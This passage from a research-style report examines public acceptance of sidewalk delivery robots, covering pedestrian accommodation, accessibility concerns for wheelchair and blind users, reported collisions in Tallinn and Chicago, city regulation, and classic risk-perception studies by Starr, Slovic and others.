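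These interviews show that people can accept a robot's presence without wanting to use it, but not how common this is. Dobrosovestnova acknowledges that all her participants had positive attitudes to delivery robots. She recruited mainly in fashionable districts of Tallinn and among highly educated professionals in Cambridge, and did not interview human couriers, whose work the robots might replace.

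### How people make way

People's behaviour on the street is harder to interpret than their answers in an interview. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship robots over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. They followed some robots from the shop to the customer, including some delivering orders the researchers had placed themselves. Pelikan also spent a week observing robots in Tallinn.

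Most people paid the robots little attention, but many adjusted to them:

- Two pedestrians walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post.
- Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a lamp post, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way.
- A restaurant worker taking in a delivery repeatedly moved a trolley and waited to put down a traffic cone until the robot had passed.
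- A window cleaner stopped work to make room. When the robot slowed down instead of passing, the cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick.

Pelikan and colleagues use the term "accommodation work" for the way people along a robot's route make room for it, without payment and often without anyone noticing. They argue that deliveries succeed partly because of this work. But people may cooperate without approving of the robot, because stepping aside takes only a second and objecting to a machine achieves nothing. Pelikan and colleagues therefore warn against treating accommodation as evidence of acceptance.

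Cheon and Shin found the same imbalance when they walked alongside delivery robots at two sites in Seoul. People consistently gave way, while the robots rarely moved to avoid them and instead sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request to pass. At the crowded city-centre site, people walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while talking on the phone. They tended not to see the knee-high robots until the last moment, which led to frequent near-collisions. At the quieter site, people often stopped to watch.

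Neither team published a count of these reactions, so their work can't show what share of pedestrians had to change course. The people being filmed may also have been more patient because a researcher was following the robot. The window cleaner's remarks, for example, may have been partly for the researcher's benefit. Still, the pattern was similar in England and South Korea, so one company's software or one country's manners are unlikely to explain it.

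### Movement that people cannot predict

Making way for a robot is harder when people can't predict what it will do next. In one of Pelikan and colleagues' recordings, a robot braked abruptly at some markings on the ground, although there was no visible obstacle, and a pedestrian walking behind almost tripped over it. The robot had presumably stopped as a precaution. The researchers write that they saw and experienced many such incidents.

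Drivers in Tallinn had a similar problem. According to Dobrosovestnova, Estonian law required them to give way to robots at designated crossings, but the robots would not move while their sensors detected headlights, so both waited. Some drivers honked to signal that a robot could go, as they might with a hesitant pedestrian, but it stayed where it was.

In Kannan and colleagues' campus survey, 98 of the 125 people who had come across delivery robots (78.4 percent) agreed that the way the robots navigated was ambiguous. Allowing for sampling error alone, the figure could be anywhere from about 71 to 86 percent. The survey's introduction probably also influenced the answers. It described the purpose of displays and lights that tell pedestrians what a robot is about to do, which implies that people find this hard to tell. Ambiguous movement is also a mild complaint, and someone could agree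 with it after a single awkward moment yet have no objection to the robots.

### Wheelchair users, blind pedestrians and older people

The small adjustments that Pelikan and colleagues filmed require a person to turn sideways or step off the kerb easily. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, in video calls of 60 to 80 minutes. All of them worried about competing with robots for space on the pavement. Ten described how they might have to make way for a robot, for example by backing up, taking another route or going onto the grass, where one participant said a wheelchair could sink. A participant who imagined leaving the pavement wondered about being able to get back onto it.

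Dropped kerbs, the short ramps between pavement and road, were another shared concern, because a wheelchair user often can't cross without one. Han and colleagues describe a robot that stopped on one and blocked a wheelchair user trying to cross the road. After she described the incident on Twitter, the company briefly withdrew its robots, but some people accused her of whining because no car had hit her. A questionnaire limited to accidents would also have missed this incident.

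When Han and colleagues showed participants a picture of several robots on a pavement, 14 of the 15 reacted negatively. Yet 12 of the 15 were interested in using delivery robots themselves, so at least 11 must have held both views. Their views are the reverse of the Tallinn interviewees', and a survey of intention to use the robots would count them as accepting. The participants reacted mostly to pictures and videos, so they may have overestimated or underestimated how difficult real encounters would be. But they know better than most people how much room a wheelchair needs and how hard it is to turn one around.

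Engineers and designers interviewed by Han and colleagues said that robot companies often address accessibility only after problems arise. The law may not force them to act sooner. Pennsylvania classifies delivery robots as pedestrians and lets them weigh up to 500 pounds (227 kilograms) without cargo and travel at up to 12 miles per hour. A wheelchair user would have far more trouble getting past a 227-kilogram robot than past one of Starship's, which weigh about 35 kilograms.

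Blind pedestrians can't see a robot coming or watch how it moves. Han and colleagues cite interviews by Bhat and Zhao in which people with visual impairments described mobile service robots as dangerous and as "unfamiliar moving obstacles". Participants complained that the robots behaved unpredictably and never made clear what they were about to do. Someone who uses a cane can learn where the lamp posts are on a regular route, but a robot may be in a different place every day. Blind people can't see signals from lights or a screen, and a robot that stops silently for safety may be the hardest for them to detect.

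Most of what these studies report about older people comes from others. One of Dobrosovestnova's interviewees described retired neighbours with mobility problems who had quickly learned to order food by robot and treated the robots almost as friends. Other interviewees said that elderly people may be unable to get out of a robot's way. Both could be true of the same person, as with the wheelchair users. About 95 of Zeng and colleagues' 345 respondents were 60 or older, but only ten were over 74, and the published results are not broken down by age. Han and colleagues' participants were 32 on average, so their answers can't be taken to represent those of frail pedestrians in their eighties.

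### Indifferent, amused and helpful bystanders

Despite the concerns above, there is plenty of evidence that robots bother few people. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of passers-by and an urban robot, reports that for much of the time most people walked past without noticing the robot, especially at sites full of commuters. Almost nobody at Cheon and Shin's busier site stopped to look at the robots. If most pedestrians felt threatened, they would presumably pay more attention.

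In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot makes a street seem less safe. They generated images of three streets in Seoul, by day and by night, with a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. Twenty-five people chose the safer-looking image from pairs showing the same street at the same time of day.

| Choice | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot, by day | 51% |
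| Delivery robot over no robot, at night | 68% |
| Humanoid over no robot, by day | 19% |
| Humanoid over no robot, at night | 37% |

By day, the delivery robot made no difference to how safe people thought the street was. At night, people more often thought that it made the street safer, and some said they felt safer with a robot on a dark street. Each of these two results comes from only 75 choices, and participants had just read that the robot "helps people". A still image also can't show a robot braking suddenly or failing to move. The study is therefore better evidence that people don't mind seeing a delivery robot than that they don't mind walking next to one.

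Jang and colleagues also had two AI models face the same choices while playing 500 invented Koreans of various ages. The models chose the delivery robot much less often when they played older people. This result reflects how the models portray old age and is not evidence of what older Koreans think.

Many of Dobrosovestnova's interviewees smiled at the robots, called them cute and freed them when they got stuck in snow. Vendors at one café called every robot "Rops", short for the Estonian word for robot. Most interviewees had helped a robot or said they would, usually because helping seemed polite or because a customer was waiting for the order. Some had held back at first because they feared breaking the robot or getting an electric shock, but this fear faded as they got used to the robots.

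This is evidence of existence acceptance, and it suggests that a survey taken in a robot's first week would underestimate later acceptance. But indifference is more ambiguous. A commuter who hasn't noticed a robot hasn't approved of it, and might object the first time it blocks the way. Street observers also miss people who have changed their route to avoid the robots. If a wheelchair user stays away for this reason, researchers filming the street will record fewer conflicts.

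Average existence acceptance can be high even when robots block some pedestrians. If 95 in 100 pedestrians barely notice a robot and five can't get past it, a city that relied on the average would overlook the five people most affected.

### What design changes have achieved

Companies and researchers have tried to make delivery robots easier to live with through signals, sounds, friendly behaviour and better yielding. The best measurements concern signals. Kannan and colleagues showed 147 people animations of a robot moving forward, stopping or turning, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how clearly different displays and lights conveyed what it was doing. Words scored higher than symbols when the robot was moving forward (5.8 against 4.74) and when it was stopping (5.32 against 4.45), although the researchers had expected symbols to be clearer. People also preferred displays to lights,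 but saw lights as a useful addition.

A difference of about one point is substantial, but participants already knew what the robot was going to do when they rated each signal. They were therefore judging how well the signal fitted the movement, and might not have understood it on a busy street. Pedestrians could also read a word such as "stop" as either an instruction to them or a statement about the robot. Some of Han and colleagues' participants doubted that people could read text on such a low machine, and nine of the 15 wanted robots to announce themselves, for example when turning or approaching.

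Sound seems to attract attention. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, more people looked at the robot when a sound was added, even among those who had been looking at their phones. An animated flag pole made no noticeable difference. More glances could prevent collisions, though the researchers did not measure this, and people who look up more often may also find the robots more annoying. Pedestrians who hear the recorded request in Seoul, for example, learn that a robot is there but are also asked to move out of its way.

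There is less evidence on friendly behaviour. Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *More than just a Tool*, put 12 Honda research employees in a virtual city where delivery robots helped people, for instance by warning them of approaching cars. Six participants welcomed robots with a social role, but seven thought robots should specialise in their practical tasks or put them first. Eleven had trouble communicating with the robots. Everyone met the helpful robots, so the study can't show whether people found them more acceptable than ordinary ones. In Dobrosovestnova's interviews, people liked it when a robot thanked them for making way, but they also liked the robots for many other reasons.

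Giving way might matter most to bystanders, but none of these studies measured how acceptance changes when a robot gives way more often. It is also unclear what giving way should involve. Stopping can be hazardous, although engineers may regard it as the safe choice. The pedestrian in England nearly tripped because a robot stopped, while the drivers in Tallinn waited because one didn't start moving. Three of Han and colleagues' participants feared that a robot would stop in the path of their wheelchair and they would have to steer around it. Several participants wanted a way to order it off the pavement.

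## From survey answers to robots on the street

Most acceptance surveys record only what respondents say they intend to do, and nobody checks later whether they ordered anything. In other fields, researchers who checked found that only about half of the people who intended to do something did it. Operators also depend on politicians, who can keep robots out of an area even if many people there want to use them.

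### How well intentions predict behaviour

The psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 422 studies in *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002). Intentions had a correlation of 0.53 with later behaviour and explained about 28 percent of its variance. In a smaller set of studies, mostly about health, 53 percent of the people who intended to act did so, compared with 7 percent of those who did not. If delivery robots are similar, only about half of the people who say in a survey that they intend to order from one will do so, and few of those who say they don't intend to will.

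In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Sheeran then looked at 47 experimental tests in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions. Intention rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36, so a little over half of the change in intention carried over into behaviour.

This makes the effect of perceived risk on orders look smaller still. If Germans saw as little risk in delivery robots as Americans do, their intention to use them would rise by 0.17 standard deviations, based on the German survey's coefficient. If intention translated into use at the same rate as in the experiments, their use of the robots would rise by only about 0.09 standard deviations.

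The gap between intention and use also appears in research on consumer technology. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu's UTAUT2 model explained 74 percent of the variance in people's intention to use mobile internet, but only 52 percent of the variance in their reported use four months later. Those respondents were already familiar with mobile internet. Half of the German respondents had only just heard of delivery robots, so their intentions probably predict use less well.

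People can also end up using robots without intending to. Uber's robots began work in Philadelphia in March 2026 with about two dozen restaurants that had volunteered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to restaurant owners, Uber has since quietly added the other restaurants on its platform in the same area unless they opt out. The number of restaurants using the robots therefore partly reflects Uber's default.

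### What 550 customers said about ordering again

The best survey of actual customers comes from China. *Out of the way, human! Understanding post-adoption of last-mile delivery robots* (Lim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 550 people who had used a delivery robot. Respondents rated how much they trusted the robots, for example to be reliable and safe, and how willing they were to use them again. The path coefficient was 0.719 from trust to reuse and 0.698 from trust to recommending the robots.

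The first figure is not comparable with the American coefficient for trust (0.080), though it is nine times as large, because trust is the only belief in the Chinese model with a direct path to reuse. Its coefficient is therefore close to a simple correlation. The correlations between trust and intention were 0.776 in the German survey and 0.644 in the American one, so people who have used the robots seem to connect the two about as strongly as people who mostly haven't.

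Lim and colleagues also modelled the sources of trust: customers who get good service find the robots better suited to the task, see more value in them and therefore trust them more. Service quality was the strongest predictor of how well the robots seemed to suit the task (0.411), while the opinions of friends and family had practically no effect (0.007). In the American survey, however, social influence was the second-strongest predictor of intention. Customers may rely less on other people's views once they have experience of their own, although one result concerns how well the robots seem to suit the task and the other concerns intention.

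The study can't show how many customers stop using the robots, because the researchers asked people to continue with the questionnaire only if they felt comfortable using the robot again. Seventy percent of the respondents were between 21 and 30, and 78 percent had a master's degree or a doctorate. They answered in late 2022, when many people in China still wanted to avoid contact with couriers because of Covid-19.

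More than half of the respondents said they used delivery robots at least frequently, but frequency of use, the study's only measure of past behaviour, had no significant effect on their stated willingness to use the robots again. This is odd, because one would expect regular customers to be the most willing. Perhaps the model's trust score already accounted for their enthusiasm, or the screening left too few reluctant people for a difference to appear.

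Operators could find out from their order records how many first-time customers order again and whether a failed delivery makes them stop. The published totals don't show this, because Starship's ten million deliveries could have gone to ten million people who tried the robots once or to 100,000 who ordered a hundred times each.

### Whether experience lowers perceived risk

Lim and colleagues did not measure perceived risk, and only 14 of Kapser's 501 German respondents had used a delivery robot, too few for a useful comparison. The best evidence on experience is indirect, because it concerns self-driving cars. *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (2019), by Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues, analysed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing the cars. Respondents who had encountered them on the street expected larger safety benefits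 from them than those who had not.

That result and the fading fear that Dobrosovestnova's interviewees described in Tallinn both suggest that experience reassures people. But neither study measured the same people's views before and after their first encounter, and people who like the technology may be more likely to notice it.

Experience with delivery robots can also make people view them less favourably. In WBEZ Chicago's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026), Chicago resident Josh Robertson says the first robot his family saw from their window felt futuristic. They stopped being amused the first time they had to step out of a robot's way, and he later started a petition to pause the city's robot programme. A retired dentist visiting Miami had a happier encounter, according to Caplin News' *'It's kind of adorable'*. She told a robot it was cute, and its screen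 displayed a thank-you message. But she was only visiting, and might feel differently after a year of meeting robots regularly.

The effect of experience probably depends on what happens and to whom. Customers typically get their meal, which gives them a reason to trust the robot. A bystander may have to walk around it, which won't necessarily become less annoying when it happens every day.

### Collisions and injuries

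The delivery robot accident with the most reported injuries so far seems to have happened in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. At about 6 p.m., a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A city bus braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The city's transport company, which runs the buses, provided the figure.

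The transport company also said the robot had driven away, and Estonia's public broadcaster reported that it left before the police arrived (Loštšin, 2026, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). Starship disputes this, saying its data show that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). Starship blamed the misread signal on the lighting at night, an illuminated advertisement and the way the traffic lights lined up.

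The crash exposes a weakness in a common safety argument. Serve says its robots carry only one three-thousandth of the kinetic energy of a car, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*. This limits how hard a robot can hit someone, but a light robot can still cause serious harm if it makes a heavy vehicle stop or swerve. The passengers in Tallinn fell because the bus braked.

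Other reported injuries involve direct contact. A woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship, alleging that a robot knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). A cyclist in New Jersey who says a robot hit him plans to sue Uber and a robot company, Cortright (2026) reports in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*.

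In Chicago, Anthony Jonas stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on the flag meant to help people notice it, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). He needed stitches.

Two robots also smashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within three days in March 2026, without injuring anyone. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve says three of its robot's sensors failed at once and the glass was hard to see. Coco says dull light hid the glass from its robot's sensors, and a remote operator then decided to avoid a post by going through the shelter.

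The Serve crash illustrates a limit of backup sensors. Clean glass in poor light can defeat several of them at once. If three sensors each missed one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss only one obstacle in a billion. Because glass can make them fail together, the true risk may be far higher. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania are therefore working on an ultrasonic sensor, since sound doesn't pass through glass as light does. The Coco crash shows that human supervision doesn't rule out such accidents either.

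### How often robots cause harm

Estimates of how often things go wrong depend heavily on who is counting:

| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Just a handful" of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles | Serve and Coco, in reports to the city | Chicago in 2025, including attacks on robots |
| One collision with a structure of this kind in over a million miles | Coco | The company's deliveries up to March 2026 |
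| About 850 incident reports | Robertson, through a form on his petition | Chicago; collisions, injuries and blocked pavements |

The first two figures come from a Chicago Tribune story republished by GovTech as *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. The companies benefit from a low count, and their staff may never hear about a pedestrian who had to step into the road. Robertson's form attracts people who already dislike the robots, and several may report the same incident. The form also covers blocked pavements, which the companies may not count as safety incidents.

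Accounts of the same accident can differ. The Tribune described a 33-year-old man who tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. This is probably the accident that Jonas described. Serve said that the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but it later processed a claim on his behalf.

If a handful means five, the companies' figures come to one incident per 6,000 miles. One injury in 30,000 miles is about 33 per million miles, but a single injury is too few to give a very useful rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 186. American road traffic injures roughly 0.75 people per million vehicle miles. Traffic statistics miss many minor injuries, and cars are far more likely to kill, so these figures don't show that robots are more dangerous. They also don't support the companies' claim that replacing cars with robots makes the city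 safer.

Coco's record of one collision in a million miles is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it is compatible with a true rate of more than five collisions per million miles.

Safety data are better for driverless taxis than for delivery robots. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, so outsiders can compare operators using the same definitions. Pavement robots do not seem to have a national equivalent. Chicago requires companies to report injuries, but a useful rate would also need the number of trips, a common definition of an incident and a way to include pedestrians' reports in the official count. The city took a step towards including those reports in December 2025, when it added a category for delivery robots to 311, its helpline for residents' complaints.

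### Blocked pavements, police tape and attacks

Several robots together can cause an obstruction that one robot wouldn't. On 31 August 2026 a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco robots blocking the pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

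Robots can also enter places that pedestrians know to avoid. In Los Angeles in 2022, a Serve robot drove under police tape.

People sometimes attack the robots too. Chicago's records for 2025 include a Coco robot recovered from a canal in July and three Serve robots that someone flipped over in December, one during a delivery. It is hard to infer public opinion from these attacks. Some may be protests, but a drunk person who tips over a robot for fun may have no view on whether the city should allow delivery robots.

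Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, had a clearer purpose when she stood in front of an Avride robot in Philadelphia and refused to move. She believes the robots are taking delivery workers' jobs. Police arrested her and charged her with disorderly conduct (Wilkins, 2026, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*). She could object to the robots over jobs even if she gave them the lowest possible risk rating.

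### Chicago's pilot programme

Chicago shows how these complaints reach politicians. In July 2022, Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a pilot programme for small robots that would carry food along pavements and over crossings (City of Chicago, 2022). The council approved it that year. The city's business and transport departments run it together, and companies need a special permit to take part.

Coco received its licence in November 2024, according to CBS News, and started in the West Loop and Fulton Market. Serve followed in September 2025 in 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By the spring of 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in Chicago. The companies say the robots travel at no more than 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians.

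Robertson's petition had about 3,700 signatures by March 2026. It asks the city to pause the programme until it has published data on safety and accessibility, held a public hearing on jobs and set clear rules. Some residents have also gone to court. Lawsuits in Chicago accuse the robots' operators of collecting facial scans without consent, according to *Food Delivery Robots In Illinois Accused Of Scanning People's Faces* (Charles, 2026).

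Early in 2026, both companies wanted to expand across the 1st Ward, one of the city's 50 council districts. Daniel La Spata, the ward's alderman (council member), surveyed residents, and 83.7 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with the plan. La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco stay in the small part of the ward where it already operated.

The survey was not a random sample, and angry residents are more likely to answer an alderman's questionnaire than people who barely notice the robots. The petition's signatures equal only about 0.14 percent of Chicago's 2.7 million people. Enough people objected to persuade an elected official, but these figures don't establish that most people in Chicago oppose the robots.

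After the bus shelter crashes, a pedestrian advocacy group said the robots "should be sent packing". Mayor Brandon Johnson replied that the pilot was serving its purpose by showing what worked and what needed to improve. The companies had to pay for the damage, and Serve changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters.

As of December 2026, the programme is still running and growing in places. Serve has just expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). But the programme will end in May 2027 unless a majority of the council votes to continue it.

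### Stricter rules in San Francisco and Toronto

San Francisco restricted delivery robots before it had large fleets. In December 2017, after a member of its governing board proposed a complete ban, the city limited each company to three robots, with a citywide total of nine. It allowed them only for testing in certain industrial areas, at up to 3 miles per hour and with a person nearby. Those limits ruled out an ordinary delivery service, even if customers wanted one.

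Toronto went further in December 2021, when its council voted to ban delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes. Disability advocates had warned that the robots could endanger people with limited mobility or sight. The ban also affected potential customers, but the council based it on the interests of people who might have to get past the robots.

In Philadelphia, the robots arrived before the council had agreed on any local rules for them, though state law already treats them as pedestrians. In May 2026, council member Young argued that the city needs to regulate the 150-pound (68-kilogram) vehicles more if it lets them drive on its pavements. Marvin's arrest five months later shows that, until it does, police may remove the person when a person and a robot are in each other's way.

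### Why Tallinn has been more welcoming

Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) notes that pavement robots have long been a familiar sight in Tallinn. The local press cited one collision between a robot and a bus before the October crash. It happened in April 2020 and hurt nobody. Estonia added delivery robots to its national traffic law in 2017, so they don't depend on a temporary city pilot.

After the October crash, Starship kept its robots away from that junction while it investigated. In Chicago, by contrast, two broken bus shelters led to calls to remove the robots altogether, although no one was injured.

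Perceived danger alone probably doesn't explain the difference. People in Tallinn have had years to get used to the robots, and Dobrosovestnova's interviewees were proud of the Estonian company that makes them. Chicago's robots belong to two Los Angeles companies and arrived as part of an experiment, which encourages residents to judge whether it has failed. But news reports and 18 interviews with people who mostly liked the robots can't show how many people in Tallinn quietly dislike them.

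### Many customers and one council

A customer who thinks delivery robots are dangerous can use a courier instead. The company loses one sale, and her neighbour can still order by robot. But a council's decision applies to every order in the area, including those from people who trust the robots completely.

Suppose 30 percent of a ward's residents would happily order by robot, 65 percent don't care and 5 percent strongly object. An acceptance survey would show a promising market. But customers have little reason to write to their alderman about a service that works, so most messages may come from the 5 percent who object. The alderman could reasonably conclude that the ward is against the robots.

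This doesn't mean the objectors are wrong or have too much influence, since they can't avoid the robots by not ordering. The 5 percent may also include the wheelchair users and blind pedestrians who have the most to lose.

La Spata asked what the city and its residents gain from the robots. Some cities are exploring ways to use data and revenue from the robots to improve pavements, according to KIRO 7's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). Smoother pavements would benefit people who never order, including wheelchair users, but a payment to the city wouldn't help someone whose path a robot is blocking.

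Companies point to another public benefit, less traffic. A manager at Serve told WBEZ Chicago that a burrito not delivered by robot will arrive in a car or truck instead. If so, a ban would add traffic, which would affect bystanders too. The argument is weaker where the robot replaces a bicycle courier, or where cheap delivery leads people to order meals they would otherwise collect on foot.

### Whether a single incident changes opinion

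The bus shelter crashes came too late to explain the opposition in Chicago's 1st Ward. By then, La Spata had surveyed residents and refused the expansion, and Robertson had collected about 3,700 signatures. Videos of the crashes spread widely and gave critics a vivid example, but nobody seems to have polled the same population before and after those crashes, or before and after the one in Tallinn.

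Driverless cars offer a better test. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and five days later a Tesla driver died in California while using the car's driver assistance system. The American Automobile Association (AAA) had been asking Americans whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle:

| AAA poll | Too afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
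| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the two deaths | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |

Fear rose by ten points after the deaths, more than chance would normally produce in polls of about 1,000 people each. It was almost as high nine months later, so the rise doesn't look like a brief reaction to the news. But fear had been even higher in early 2017, before either crash, and the polls can't show how much of the rise was due to the two deaths and how much to other things people heard about driverless cars that winter.

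## Why imposed and catastrophic risks are judged by other standards

Pedestrians who encounter delivery robots bear an imposed risk, meaning one that comes from an activity somebody else chose. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people judge such risks, mostly those from nuclear power, chemical plants and aircraft. They found that people often want more protection from imposed risks than from risks they choose, although the best-known estimate of the difference, a factor of about 1,000, is based on a handful of data points.

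Regulators set numerical limits on the risk to people who did not consent to it, and some set separate limits for accidents that could kill many people at once. Such accidents are so rare that years of trouble-free operation provide little evidence of how likely they are.

### Starr's comparison of voluntary and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk society accepts in return for a technology's benefits. Starr used accident statistics instead of a survey. According to Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975), this approach assumes that accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths the public puts up with, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to guide later decisions.

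The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the risk of each activity as the chance of death per hour that a person is exposed to it.
2. Estimate the benefit in dollars per person per year. For a voluntary activity such as skiing, this is what the average participant spends on it. For an imposed one such as electricity generation, it is what the activity adds to the average person's income.
3. Plot risk against benefit, and compare the voluntary activities with the imposed ones.

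At the same level of benefit, the voluntary risks were roughly 1,000 times as high as the imposed ones. If skiers accept one death per million hours on the slopes, a power station that brought each person the same benefit could cause only one death per billion hours of exposure. People who live nearby are exposed around the clock, so this would mean about nine deaths a year for every million of them.

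Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

### Why the factor of 1,000 is unreliable

Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and got different results. The line for imposed risks was based on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr assigned no benefit to natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily, which leaves three. Two of those are doubtful examples of imposed risk, because most people who drive or fly have chosen to.

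In the new fit, voluntary risk rose with about the 1.8th power of the benefit and imposed risk with about the sixth power, so the ratio between them changes with the benefit. If the gap were 1,000-fold at one level of benefit, it would be about 54-fold at twice that level and would vanish at about five times that level.

The results also depend on the method used to value benefits. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen show that another reasonable method gives only about $100. By Starr's cube rule, a benefit ten times smaller justifies a risk 1,000 times smaller. At $100, electricity would therefore fall on the line for voluntary risks, closing the whole gap for electricity.

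Otway and Cohen call any numerical ratio speculative, though they accept that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter. They add that Starr included proper caveats, which people citing the work often left out.

A more basic problem is that accident records can't show whether people consented to a risk. Someone who lives beside a power station may have accepted the danger or had no way to refuse it, and the death rate is the same in both cases.

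Surveys that ask people directly can give factors far below 1,000. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995) that people valued preventing a death on the London Underground, where passengers have little control, about 50 percent more than preventing one on the roads. Passengers still choose to take the train, so this result reflects control more than consent.

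### Dread and unfamiliarity

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's approach in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people what they thought of existing risks. The 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, rated 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Later researchers reused the study's title for driverless cars.

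Participants said that an activity should be safer in half of their judgements, and found the risk about right in only 40 percent. This is a problem for Starr's method, because people had lived with these risks for years without considering them acceptable. Starr was partly right about benefits, however, as participants would accept somewhat more risk from more beneficial activities, with a correlation of 0.42 or 0.31 depending on the group.

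Participants also rated each activity on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions in overlapping ratings, and found two. Slovic described them in *Perception of Risk* (1987), drawing on later studies:

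- Dread risk covers hazards that people fear on a gut level, cannot control and expect to be fatal or catastrophic. It also covers an unfair split between those who benefit and those who bear the risk.
- Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science.

Hazards that score high on dread tend to seem riskier, and people want them regulated more strictly. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Delivery robots would probably score fairly high on unfamiliarity, because they are new and move unpredictably, but low on dread, because people don't expect one to kill many people at once.

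Whether people choose a risk mattered less in the 1978 ratings than Starr's comparison implies. Perceived risk had a correlation of only 0.08 with how involuntary an activity was, compared with 0.64 with dread. But participants were rating the chance of dying, and people can object to an imposed risk without thinking it is large.

Slovic also argued that the public reaction to an accident depends on what people infer from it about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm, because people understand trains. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it convinced many Americans that worse accidents could follow. The same reasoning may partly explain why two broken bus shelters in Chicago led to calls to remove the city's delivery robots.

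### What a replication found

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited in 2013 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the website that the American delivery robot survey also used.

| | 1978 study | 2013 data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that an activity should be safer | 50% | 26% |
| Judgements that the risk is about right | 40% | 66% |
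| Variation in the nine ratings explained by unknown risk | 59% | 47% |
| Variation in the nine ratings explained by dread risk | 21% | 37% |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with benefit, in the group that first rated risks | 0.42 | −0.19 |

The order of the 30 risks had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, and the same two dimensions appeared. Dread had become more important and now included how involuntary and uncontrollable a risk is. This fits Starr's distinction better than the 1978 results did.

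Nuclear power was an extreme case of unknown risk in 1978 but had become much more familiar by 2013, when it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on that measure. Participants still rated its potential to kill many people at once at almost 6 out of 7. People can therefore get used to a technology and still dread its worst accident.

The link between benefit and acceptable risk disappeared, but this may be due to an error. In the published averages, people wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but were largely content with the current safety of smoking and handguns. Carelessness is unlikely to explain these strange answers, because two separate groups gave much the same ones. Mislabelled rows would explain them, and if the same mistake affected the analysis, it could have hidden a real correlation.

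Both samples were also too small for Fox-Glassman and Weber to test most of the changes statistically. The original participants were more alike than the later ones, so some differences may reflect who took part.

Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action*, a study of Americans' reactions to 100 public risks, argues that people's priorities mainly reflect value judgements, including judgements about the victims, and depend less on errors about how large the risks are. If that is right, accurate accident statistics would not correct dread as if it were a mistake, or stop people from wanting extra protection for those who never chose a risk.

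### Limits for people who did not consent

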